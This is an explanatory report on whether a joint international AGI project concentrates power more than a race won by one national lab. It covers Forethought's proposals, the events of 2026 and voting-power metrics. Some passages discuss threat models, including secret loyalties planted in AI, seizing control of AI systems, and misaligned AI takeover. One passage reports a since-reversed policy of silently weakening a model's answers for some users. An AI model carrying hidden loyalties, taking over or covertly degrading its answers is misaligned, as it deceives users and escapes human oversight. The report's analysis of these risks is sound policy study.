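# Whether a joint AGI project concentrates power more than a race won by one national lab

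## What arrangements are being compared?

In a joint AGI project, several governments would sponsor and oversee a single programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, at least as well and more cheaply. Supporters expect AGI to give great power to whoever controls it, and they would rather have several governments hold that power than one government or company. They also expect a single project to face less pressure to hurry, leaving more time for safety work. But a project can only remove that pressure if nobody else is building AGI. A joint project meant to stop one country from dominating the rest would therefore be a monopoly itself, and the world would depend on the project's internal rules to keep it harmless.

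Supporters of a joint project also recognise that it could concentrate power. The research organisation Forethought published the most detailed recent design, and its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares a joint project with the likely alternatives. Forethought considers a joint project better on power than a project run by the US government alone, because the other members could restrain any one country and so reduce the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. It considers a joint project worse on power than regulated private companies, because centralisation could lead to "concentration and abuse of power". Whether a joint project concentrates power therefore depends on what would have happened without it, and forecasts of that differ widely.

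### Basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ. Forethought's requires AI to be cheaper than human workers at any level of expertise, which Forethought concedes is a much higher bar than some people mean. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area, regardless of cost. The difference would matter in a treaty, since some of its deadlines could run from the day AGI arrives. Forethought's draft treaty would have an expert committee determine that day, if one is needed.

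Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Forethought expects an AGI project to go on and build it. That step could be short if AI does the work of improving AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. A rapid rise in capability of this kind is called an intelligence explosion. Forethought mentions a gain in algorithmic efficiency of five orders of magnitude within a year, enough to get the same performance from a hundred-thousandth of the computing. Nobody has seen progress like that. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening, although AI agents could already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days.

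Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, so a thief who gets the weights gets most of what the developer spent years and billions on. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. These are much harder to hide or steal than a file of weights, so many proposals regulate AI through compute. Training is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only if the project approved and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. That threshold is ten times the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts, required companies to notify the government of their training plans until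 it was reversed in January 2025.

### The three arrangements and the hybrids between them

In a joint project, the governments of several countries sponsor one AGI effort and have a real say in it. A national programme that accepts foreign money and scientists but gives foreign governments no vote would not qualify. Governments need not do the engineering themselves. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. A joint project could in principle exist alongside rival projects, but the main proposals ask members to give up comparable work of their own.

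A national winner is a company or government project in one country that reaches AGI first and keeps a large lead. The line between public and private projects can blur. Hastings-Woodhouse analyses a scenario in which the US government puts all AGI development into one project under its direct control. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct the supply of materials and compel companies to accept national defence contracts, might make this possible without formally nationalising any company. If the government took up most of the available compute, nobody else could train at the frontier, even without a ban. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers and officials dispute how far the Act reaches in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

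The third possibility is competing projects: several developers, in one country or many, with roughly comparable AI. Of the three, this is the closest to the situation in late 2026. OpenAI profits from this arrangement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, defend it in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, writing that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". The competitors' locations matter, though, because five comparable laboratories in California would spread power among companies but do very little to spread it among countries.

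Real proposals tend to fall between these types. Three hybrids come up repeatedly.

The US-led coalition is a joint project with a dominant member. In Forethought's version, five of the nine founding countries already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the chip supply chain depends on the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold a narrow majority of the votes, but major decisions would need to meet a higher threshold. How far such a project differs from a national winner with allies depends on whether it keeps to that threshold under pressure.

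A UN-wide project would be open to every state. Forethought thinks this option is more legitimate and more likely to include China, which would reduce the chance of a race or a conflict. It also thinks a UN-wide project would be less feasible and more prone to deadlock in the Security Council, and would require more concessions to authoritarian governments.

A coalition of middle powers, meaning rich and technically able countries other than the United States and China, could also build its own project. Forethought calls this an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker that became a rival to American ones, and sees it mainly as a bargaining threat. Other democracies could start to build, threaten to cut corners and race, or buy up chips and refuse to use them outside a shared project, until the United States agreed to let them in. If they carried out the threat, the project would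 be joint, but it would add one more serious developer to the field, whereas the other two hybrids aim to leave only one.

### How the idea developed

Most of these schemes follow a model older than the field of AI, in which an international body does the dangerous work and everyone else is free to do the harmless kind. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would dispose of them once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, in part because the plan removed the veto over punishment for violations, and had its own bomb within a few years.

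The Manhattan Project and CERN come up more often in discussions of AI, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) notes that earlier scholarship often suggested them as the closest analogues. They differ sharply in how much they concentrated power. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret. British and Canadian scientists took part, but the US Army ran it, and in 1946 Congress stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states and publishes its results. It has never had a monopoly, since any country that can afford an accelerator may build one. A "CERN for AI" in the strict sense would therefore be one more laboratory in the race, and most people who use the phrase want more than that. Forethought objects to both comparisons because AGI would be a general-purpose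 technology with mainly commercial uses. It prefers the example of Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making MAGIC the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its signatories would enforce this through a global moratorium on all other advanced development. Member states would support MAGIC collectively and share the benefits equitably among themselves. Narrow AI, which does particular tasks, would remain legal elsewhere, much as Baruch's authority would have licensed the safer uses of atomic energy. The proposal aims to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. A monopoly is attractive for that purpose, but it would worry someone whose main concern is the abuse of power.

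In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was a plan for one country to win the race, and many advocates of joint development hope to prevent this kind of project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project would be wise, but suggests ways to make one less dangerous. These include a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to block the training of new models, and a division to prepare for emergencies such as an attempt to seize power from inside.

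Forethought published its seven-part series on 26 January 2026. Its central claim is that a joint project could secure most of the benefits by giving countries other than the United States real influence over a fairly small number of decisions, while the United States handled the rest from day to day. Another note in the series suggests holding a convention instead of a project, or before one. When AI crossed set capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call other nations together to draft treaties. Forethought describes most of the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and does not plan to continue this line of research for now. This caveat matters because no other public design goes into comparable detail about votes, equity and the location of data centres.

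### Where things stand in December 2026

No joint AGI project exists, and no major government has proposed one. In the second half of 2026, governments and companies have talked a great deal across borders about common standards and limits for AI, but these would leave development with the organizations already doing it.

OpenAI has been the most active company. In July, Altman argued that no single country should be left to dominate the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He proposed an American-led forum that would set standards, assess risks, and make AI available to the countries and companies that followed the rules. The forum would widen access to AI without involving anyone new in developing it. On 9 September, Lehane called for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and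 deciding when development should slow or stop. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed complementary national and international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents, and included the heading "The United States should lead".

Diplomacy that month went in several directions. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier had discussed a channel for warning each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Aguirre (2026) wrote in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that, at the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Trump's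 position is a serious obstacle to a US-led coalition, which cannot start without the United States. Even the companies' sharper critics were not asking for a joint project. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wanted each country to license and punish AI developers under its own laws, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement.

On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that OpenAI did not specify where the first limit would be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. OpenAI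 says it wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind, and that pausing its own training in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from a company that would keep building under the rules it proposes. On the same day Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published legislative proposals for pacing frontier AI, as Faisal (2026) noted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, whereas OpenAI's post gave governments no legislative role.

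The UK Prime Minister's Office made its own proposal that day, announcing in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the UK would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under its four parts, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain has put the compact ahead of a law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 adopted all four parts, outsiders would know more about what the leading developers were doing, but the same companies, in the same few countries, would still own the strongest systems.

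### Three tests

The following sections compare the arrangements using three tests. The first is the distribution of control: who possesses the strongest AI, who may decide how it is trained and used, and who else can use it and on what terms. An arrangement can change one of these without changing the others. Altman's forum, for example, would spread the use of AI widely without changing who possesses the strongest AI.

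Ease of capture is how easily one state, one firm or a small group could take effective control of a project meant to serve more people. Voting rules alone are a poor guide to this. Forethought's proposed project would give nine governments a vote but keep half its data centres in one of their countries, and the host could be tempted to seize the machines and ignore the votes. Forethought anticipates this and proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use.

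The last test is reversibility, or how far people could undo an arrangement that turned out badly. Forethought's draft treaty is interim, and permanent arrangements would have to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expiry date binds only as long as the other members can enforce it, and by then the project might have AI that no one outside it could match.

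## In what ways can power over AI be concentrated?

Power over AI has at least three parts. Capability means having the strongest systems and the means to run and improve them. Decision authority means deciding how to train, release and use them. Access means being able to use them, and it can vary in how strong a system someone can use and on what terms.

One government or company could hold all three kinds of power, but one kind can also be concentrated while another is spread out. A joint project could keep its chips in one data centre, in one country, while nine governments voted on what to train there. A company that owned the world's best model could sell it to anyone. A dozen companies could each own a frontier model and still need the same government's permission to release it.

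### Who decided in the summer of 2026

In June 2026, American AI companies came close to needing government permission to offer their most advanced models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. Participation was voluntary, and the order ruled out using it to create a licensing system. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by cutting off every customer, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI said only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol.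 The same day, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Both companies still had their models. For a few weeks, they had lost the power to choose their customers.

People dispute how much authority the government took. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of this administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the threat of export controls made the voluntary scheme compulsory. A White House official told CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026) that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The order to Anthropic is the firmest evidence of control, since a US official confirmed it. OpenAI was formally answering a request, but it came two weeks after its chief rival had lost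 all its customers for the same class of model.

The White House finished its review framework in August but kept it secret, so outsiders cannot settle the matter by reading the rules. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. Gao (2026) wrote in a Chinese-language report for the news outlet Yicai that it applied only to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer or its partners, and not to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

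### Owning, renting and downloading

The ability to run an AI model can be split between its developer and the companies that own the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A chip owner could therefore stop a developer from running its model without obtaining the weights. A joint project that rented its data centres would have the same weakness. Chip ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

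Access to AI can differ in quality as well as in who has it. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that allowed the company to weaken a model's answers, without telling the user, when the user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects more to Anthropic making this decision than to the policy itself, arguing that a company that controls access to frontier AI can start to see itself as the technology's governor.

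Open weights come closest to giving people with access a capability of their own, because anyone who downloads them can alter the model and the developer cannot take it back. However, the best open models are behind by about four months for the period since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That gap matters little to most businesses today, but in an intelligence explosion, models four months apart could differ greatly in capability.

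### Barnett's three kinds of concentration

The researcher Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, noticed that people who disagree about whether AI is concentrated are often talking about different things. He separates three:

- **Development:** how few organisations produce the leading models.
- **Service provision:** how few companies host models and offer them to users. One developer could license its model to hundreds of hosts.
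- **Control:** how few people direct what AI systems actually do. At one extreme every major system obeys the US president, and at the other billions of users each set their own tasks.

In October 2024 Barnett judged that AI development was becoming concentrated and that service provision probably was too, but that control was still spread among many users. He thought this mattered for the danger of misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with people's, because a single AI agent seizing the world is more plausible if all the systems already act under one command than if millions of users are directing them toward different ends.

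Barnett's "control" is narrower than decision authority. A user who tells a model to write a contract controls that task but has no say in what the developer trains next or whether it keeps offering the model. In the terms used above, most of what Barnett counts as decentralised control is good access.

A reader commenting on Barnett's post made a similar objection, arguing that the three kinds are linked because whoever controls the development or hosting of AI can cut everyone else off, and probably would during a rapid takeoff. Barnett replied that Amazon could in principle seize the servers it rents out, but doesn't because it depends on its customers' money. He said contracts and law could protect people who rent AI in the same way. He conceded that a government might turn out to have been in control all along, since it could nationalise the industry. In that case, he said, observers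 would have misjudged who held control, but the distinction would still be valid.

The distinction holds, but the objector has the stronger practical argument, because in June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to two models days after launch, regardless of what their contracts promised. Barnett's defence also works only while the host needs customers. A joint project funded by governments would need them less than Amazon does, and so would a developer that could earn more by using its AI in-house than by renting it out.

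### Four meanings of "democratising" AI

Calls to spread power over AI are as ambiguous as complaints about its concentration. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that AI companies used "democratisation" for four different aims. Democratising use means letting more people use AI. Democratising development means helping more people design and build it. Democratising profits means sharing out the money, which others often describe as sharing the benefits. Democratising governance means giving more of the people affected a say in decisions about use, development and profits.

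These aims can conflict. Few people need an AI tool for discovering drugs, and someone could use the same tool to find new poisons. The public might reasonably want only a few licensed laboratories to have the tool, as long as everyone can get the medicines. Following the public's wishes would make governance more democratic but use less so. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wider use or development is only good if the people it affects want it. On this view, whether a joint project is democratic depends more on how its AI is governed than on whether it sells that AI to the whole world or restricts it.

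This ordering assumes that those who govern can enforce their decisions. Seger and colleagues describe how Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case. A week later the weights had leaked and anyone could download them. Meta still had the right to decide who used LLaMA, but it could do little to enforce that right.

Profits can be concentrated or shared separately from capability, authority and access. A country could receive a large income from AGI without having a vote on it or a copy of it. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Seger and colleagues discuss, companies would make a binding commitment to give away part of their profits if those ever exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's output, such as 1%. The recipients would be better off, but they would depend on someone being able to enforce that commitment against a company that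 would be the richest in history.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets out a "Democracy Levels" framework, with milestones for judging how democratic an organisation's decisions about AI are. These milestones suit a joint project better than a yes-or-no test, since governments could share decisions with each other without sharing any with the public.

### Among states and among people

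Power over AI can be concentrated in one or a few states, or in a few people within a state or project. Someone who fears American domination worries about the first kind, while someone who fears dictatorship worries about the second. Both may object to "concentration of power" yet want different remedies.

If nine governments each have a vote in a joint project, no single country can decide alone. But power could still be concentrated in a small group, because nine leaders could cast those votes and only a few hundred engineers might be able to access the model's weights. A national project that answered to a legislature, independent courts and a free press might involve more people in its decisions than a joint project run by a closed committee. If that national project were American, though, the United States would still dominate other countries.

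Power can also shift at one level without shifting at the other. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes a country or laboratory pulling ahead, either gradually or suddenly through an intelligence explosion. It also describes a route that requires no new lead, in which someone hacks the AI systems, gives them specific loyalties, or takes control of them by policy or force. After such a seizure, each country might have as much AI as before, but with different people in charge of it.

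### Counting the holders

A single number can summarise how evenly people share something. Political scientists use one called the effective number of parties, which Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera published in 1979, and the same formula gives an effective number of holders of AI:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one holder's share of the total, written as a fraction. Five holders with equal shares give 5, and a single holder gives 1. Five holders with unequal shares give a number in between, because squaring makes large shares count for more. Economists call the sum in the denominator the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration.

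Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI had about 28% of their combined total, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta's laboratory 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. These shares give an effective number of about 4.5 developers, though the estimates are rough. Count countries instead of developers and the answer for the same five is 1. (Including Chinese developers would raise both figures.)

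The measure can miss one member's control over a joint body, as an invented example shows. Suppose four rival developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the world's most advanced AI. The squares of these shares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the effective number is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. Then suppose a joint body takes over all of that AI, with 52% of the votes for its largest member and 6% for each of eight others. The squares add up to 0.2704 + 8 × 0.0036 = 0.2992, so the effective number is again about 3.3. But if the body decides by simple majority, its largest member wins every vote, even when the other eight oppose it.

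Political scientists have the same trouble with parliaments, where the formula counts more than one party even when a single party has a majority and can govern alone. *The effective number of relevant parties* (Caulier and Dumont, 2009) corrects this by replacing each party's share of seats in the formula with its share of voting power. It counts how often each party's departure would turn a winning combination of parties into a losing one, across all possible winning combinations. A party's share of the total count is its voting power, called the normalised Banzhaf index.

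For the invented joint body, the result depends on the threshold:

- **Simple majority:** Only the largest member is ever decisive. The effective number is 1, and Caulier and Dumont would call that member a dictator and the other eight dummies.
- **Two-thirds:** The largest member needs at least three others, and the others can pass nothing without it. The effective number is about 2.9.
- **Unanimity:** Every member is equally decisive, so the effective number is 9.

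Changing the voting threshold can shift power without changing anyone's votes, so the higher threshold for major decisions in Forethought's draft treaty matters more than the exact size of the American majority. Even the corrected figure for voting power can mislead, because it treats every combination of members as equally likely, when close allies may nearly always vote together. It also doesn't account for what happens when a vote fails. If the project is already doing what its largest member wants, that member only needs a veto to keep things as they are, and a unanimity rule gives it one.

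Neither calculation accounts for physical possession or the ability to leave. If a member with 6% of the votes hosts the data centres, its share is still 6%, even though its soldiers are the ones who could seize them. Each of the four rivals could quarrel with the others and go on building AI with its own staff and machines, but a country that left the joint body would take only what it already held. It would become a rival if it had a copy of the weights and enough chips, and otherwise it would just lose its vote.

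### The three arrangements compared

Access is the hardest dimension to assess, because a monopolist decides who gets it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, but warns that this policy would be easier to reverse than real competition. A national winner might also share its power, for example by publishing its models, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that this too would be the winner's choice.

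| Arrangement | Capability | Decision authority | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | One project has the strongest AI. *Assumes that members give up comparable work and nobody outside catches up.* | Several governments share it. *Assumes that no member can carry major decisions alone and that the host obeys the votes.* | As wide as the members agree to make it. *Assumes that they can agree, and that a later vote does not close it.* |
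| National winner | One company or government has the strongest AI. *Assumes that its lead lasts and nobody steals the weights.* | The winner and its own government hold it. *Assumes that no foreign state has enough leverage to demand a say.* | As wide as the winner and its government allow. *Assumes that they gain more by selling the AI than by keeping it to themselves.* |
| Competing projects | Several developers have comparable AI. *Assumes that none pulls far ahead and that they do not all depend on one owner's chips.* | Each developer decides for itself, within its country's laws. *Assumes that no one government can direct them all.* | Wide, because developers compete for customers. *Assumes that they do not collude and that governments let them sell.* |

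## How does having only one project concentrate power?

A joint project and a national winner would each leave one developer at the frontier, so some of their effects on power should be the same. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined those effects in Forethought's 2024 paper on whether there should be just one Western AGI project. They had an American project in mind and assumed that no plausible AGI developer existed outside the United States and China. They used "centralising" to mean merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader, either of which would need a lot of help from the US government. Davidson added in the paper's comments that regulation doesn't count as centralising. Even if a government approved every large training run, there would still be several projects as long as several developers did the training.

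### What a merger would change

A merged project would have more chips, money and researchers than any of the projects that went into it. It would also have no Western rivals. Hadshar and Davidson think rivals can help expose misuse, because few organisations have the expertise to tell whether a frontier developer is misusing its models, and a competitor has both the expertise and a motive to expose it. Competitors may also publish safety research to look more responsible than each other, and they have to convince customers that their AI serves the customers' interests. A lone developer could neglect both without losing business.

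Hadshar and Davidson worry especially about secret loyalties, which are hidden biases in an AI toward its developer or a small group. Someone could use them to seize power, and they would be harder to find if there were only one project, because fewer independent experts would be looking. But Hadshar and Davidson concede that in a fierce race, chief executives may find it easier to justify skipping the checks that would catch a secret loyalty.

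Competition also gives developers a reason to sell their best AI quickly and cheaply, while a single project could delay selling. One reader of Forethought's paper doubted this because a monopolist can charge high prices, which gives it a strong reason to sell. For example, a service might cost $10 million to set up and make $100 million for a sole seller. If five equally good developers entered the market, competition would push prices down to the cost of running the models and each would lose its $10 million, so all five might decide not to enter. The reader considered this unlikely in practice, and companies with comparable models do sell them.

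Hadshar replied that a monopolist could sell customers weaker models at a large mark-up and keep the strongest for itself, to extend its lead. The reader accepted this. Another reader objected that people could wait a few years for the benefits. Davidson answered that the worry was a "massive power imbalance" between people with advanced AI and people without it, not the delay.

Finally, Hadshar and Davidson expect the US government to work more closely with one project than it could with several, because there is only one president and senior officials have limited time. The project would gain some of the state's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. The US government has since restricted the customers of two competing companies, both in June 2026, which suggests that having several developers is a weak defence against this loss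 of independence.

Keeping AI companies and the government independent of each other also matters, because companies can be a check on the government and a merger would weaken that check. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said government oversight of AI companies might prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so.

How much a merger concentrates power depends on how concentrated power would have become without it, so a merger adds less if one competitor was going to win outright. Hadshar and Davidson describe a case in which merging spreads power. Separate American projects would have pulled so far ahead that the United States could dominate China, but bureaucracy slows the merged project enough to prevent this. They give this case little weight because it requires so many things to be true at once.

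### How much of this applies to a joint project

Hadshar and Davidson briefly consider what would change if the Western projects were spread over several countries. They think centralising would then do more good, because racing is harder to regulate across borders, but also more harm, because power would have been more dispersed beforehand.

The concern about losing rivals applies fully to a joint project. Under the draft treaty that Will MacAskill wrote for Forethought, members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project, which would remove potential competitors in every member country rather than just one. Member governments could send their own experts to inspect the project, which would replace some of the scrutiny that competitors provide. But members would receive a share of the profits, so they would have less to gain from a scandal than a competitor would.

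A joint project could also gather more resources than an American one. MacAskill suggests that governments could commit to buying huge numbers of chips in advance, waive environmental rules for data centres, and redirect electricity to them. The countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment might agree to supply the most advanced chips only to the project. He wants the project's training runs to be large enough to put it decisively ahead of everyone else. The largest run might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

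A joint project would face little pressure to give people access too, since a monopolist has little reason to share its best models. MacAskill's design adds a reason to restrict access, because the project would use it to discourage competitors. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap but limited access to the project's AI and some of the profits, while countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members. Access could discourage competitors only if the project was able to take it away.

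A joint project could reduce entanglement with any one government. MacAskill argues in Forethought's note on AGI and world government that if one member became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. He also thinks a coalition of democracies is safer than a single democracy because few democratic leaders want to be dictators. A single country might happen to elect one who does, but the typical leader in a coalition is much less likely to want that.

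Some invented numbers show how strong this argument could be. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting authoritarian power, the chance that at least five of them did would be about 0.09%. But that calculation assumes equal votes. MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary decisions alone, so the risk for those decisions is still 10%. The calculation also assumes that the chances are independent, but authoritarian movements often spread from one country to another.

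Joint control would also weaken some outside restraints. MacAskill concedes that other countries could threaten a single leading country with war, or refuse to sell it parts for making chips, until it shared its model weights. These threats would be less effective against a coalition that had more military power, included the whole chip supply chain, and left fewer potential adversaries outside. He thinks a private company would be the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government could take it over. A joint project therefore depends more on its members to restrain each other.

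### Limiting what the project may do

Hadshar and Davidson consider several ways to make a single project less powerful. The project could license its models to competing sellers and publish information about its capabilities and risk assessments. The law could also restrict its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians.

Davidson's most developed suggestion, in the comments on Forethought's paper, is to limit the project to pre-training, testing for catastrophic risks, and any further training those two jobs require. Pre-training is the expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. More than five private companies would do everything else, including adapting the models to particular uses, building products and selling access. Only the project could increase the computing used in pre-training,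 so Western developers would not race to the bottom on safety at that stage. The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying.

Davidson says this needs more work, and it has a large gap. The permitted further training includes making AI agents that do AI research. If those agents caused an intelligence explosion, the project would have them first, even if it was not allowed to sell anything. The private companies would also depend on the project for each new model. If the project stopped sharing, they could keep competing with the last model they received, but would quickly fall behind.

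Hadshar and Davidson object more generally that all such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals even if nobody in government is paying attention, whereas a single project that stopped licensing its models would face consequences only if someone with authority over it chose to impose them. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a convincing explanation of what would make the project obey its rules once it had become enormously powerful.

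The members of a joint project would have a selfish reason to defend the rules that protected them from each other, but less reason to defend those that protected outsiders. For example, a two-thirds majority might agree to stop licensing models to the rest of the world because every member expected to gain from it. MacAskill's draft treaty would make this fairly easy, since major decisions, including treaty amendments, require consent only from members.

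A more robust approach might be to share governance but keep the developers separate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a coalition whose members coordinate to build several AGIs, each using its own computers. If one member broke the rules, the others would still have comparable AI. But the coalition would have more systems to protect from theft.

### The One Ring

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who commented on drafts of Hadshar and Davidson's paper, objects to a single winning project on moral grounds. He compares it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which could give its owner power over the rest of the world and corrupted people who meant to use it well.

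Part of Cotton-Barratt's argument applies even to a project that behaves perfectly. If the project could take over the world, everyone else would depend on its goodwill, much as a slave depends on a kind master. He thinks there is something wrong with putting people in that position without their consent. He considers a large coalition of countries better than one company or country, but the objection would still apply if their citizens hadn't agreed to the project. That agreement would be hard to get if AI was improving very quickly.

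He also explains how power might corrupt the project. People behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Someone with enough power no longer needs the rewards or fears the punishments, and hears less criticism because subordinates are afraid to give it. An organisation that expects to become this powerful would also attract people who want power. With three projects instead of one, each could still punish the others for bad behaviour, although they might collude.

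This argument rests on ordinary psychology, and it fits a national winner better than a joint project. Governments in a coalition would still need each other's votes, so they would feel some of the pressure that Cotton-Barratt thinks keeps people honest. People in other countries could put much less of that pressure on a national winner. Cotton-Barratt deliberately argued only one side, and he accepts that a single project could still be the best option available.

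### If nobody controls the AI

These arguments all assume that people will control the AI. One reader of Forethought's paper objected that if AI takes over, it hardly matters how many human organisations were building it. The reader did not want either the US defence department or a company to control the future, but preferred almost any human group to a permanent loss of human control. On this view, a joint project is worth its political dangers if it makes an AI takeover much less likely.

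Having more AGI projects could raise the risk of catastrophe, because one misaligned AI might be enough to cause it. If every project had an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI, the risk of getting at least one would be 5% with a single project and 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, with five. This holds even if no project cuts corners to win a race.

Hadshar replied that a misaligned AI would do more harm if it had no rivals than if powerful, well-behaved AIs could oppose it. Davidson added that one responsible laboratory could improve everyone's chances by finding and sharing a way to align AI, or by producing convincing evidence of danger. He thought this benefit would outweigh the risk added by having more projects for the next few years, but that the balance could reverse once AI could design weapons that might end the world. After further conversations about racing, he said two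 projects were probably better than either one or six.

Hadshar doubts that a high risk of AI takeover justifies centralising, because centralising might intensify the race with China and so raise that risk. She also told 80,000 Hours that the distinction between humans and AIs holding power is less important than it seems, since similar processes could lead to either. She separates them mainly to make the problem easier to study. But a reader who thinks a takeover is likely has good reason to trade some protection against human tyranny for more time to work on safety. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and they acknowledge that a higher estimate could change their conclusion.

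### Why Forethought's researchers reach different conclusions

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising Western AGI development would be bad overall, although they are very uncertain. MacAskill, in his work for Forethought, tentatively favours a joint project. He compares it separately with three alternatives:

| Alternative | In favour of a joint project | Against a joint project |
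|---|---|---|
| US-only government project | Restrains any one country; is more legitimate; is likelier to share benefits formally; may have a larger lead, with more time to pause and less pressure to build dangerous military AI | More bureaucracy, which could cause delays or dangerous mistakes; more participants, which could make security harder |
| Regulated private companies | A likelier monopoly, with less racing and more time for safety; more government involvement, which could improve security | More centralised, with a greater risk of abuse of power and less innovation |
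| UN-led project | Easier to achieve; smaller concessions to authoritarian states; less exposed to Security Council deadlock | Weaker legitimacy; China is likelier to stay out, which raises the risk of a race or a conflict |

The second row is the closest to Hadshar and Davidson's comparison. In that case, MacAskill shares their concern about concentrated power, which he lists among his main hesitations about a joint project. He disagrees with them about how large the benefits of a monopoly would be. He thinks that being able to pause for even a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to gain less time than his view suggests, because China would probably respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the American models. They also think regulation could control much of the racing between Western companies.

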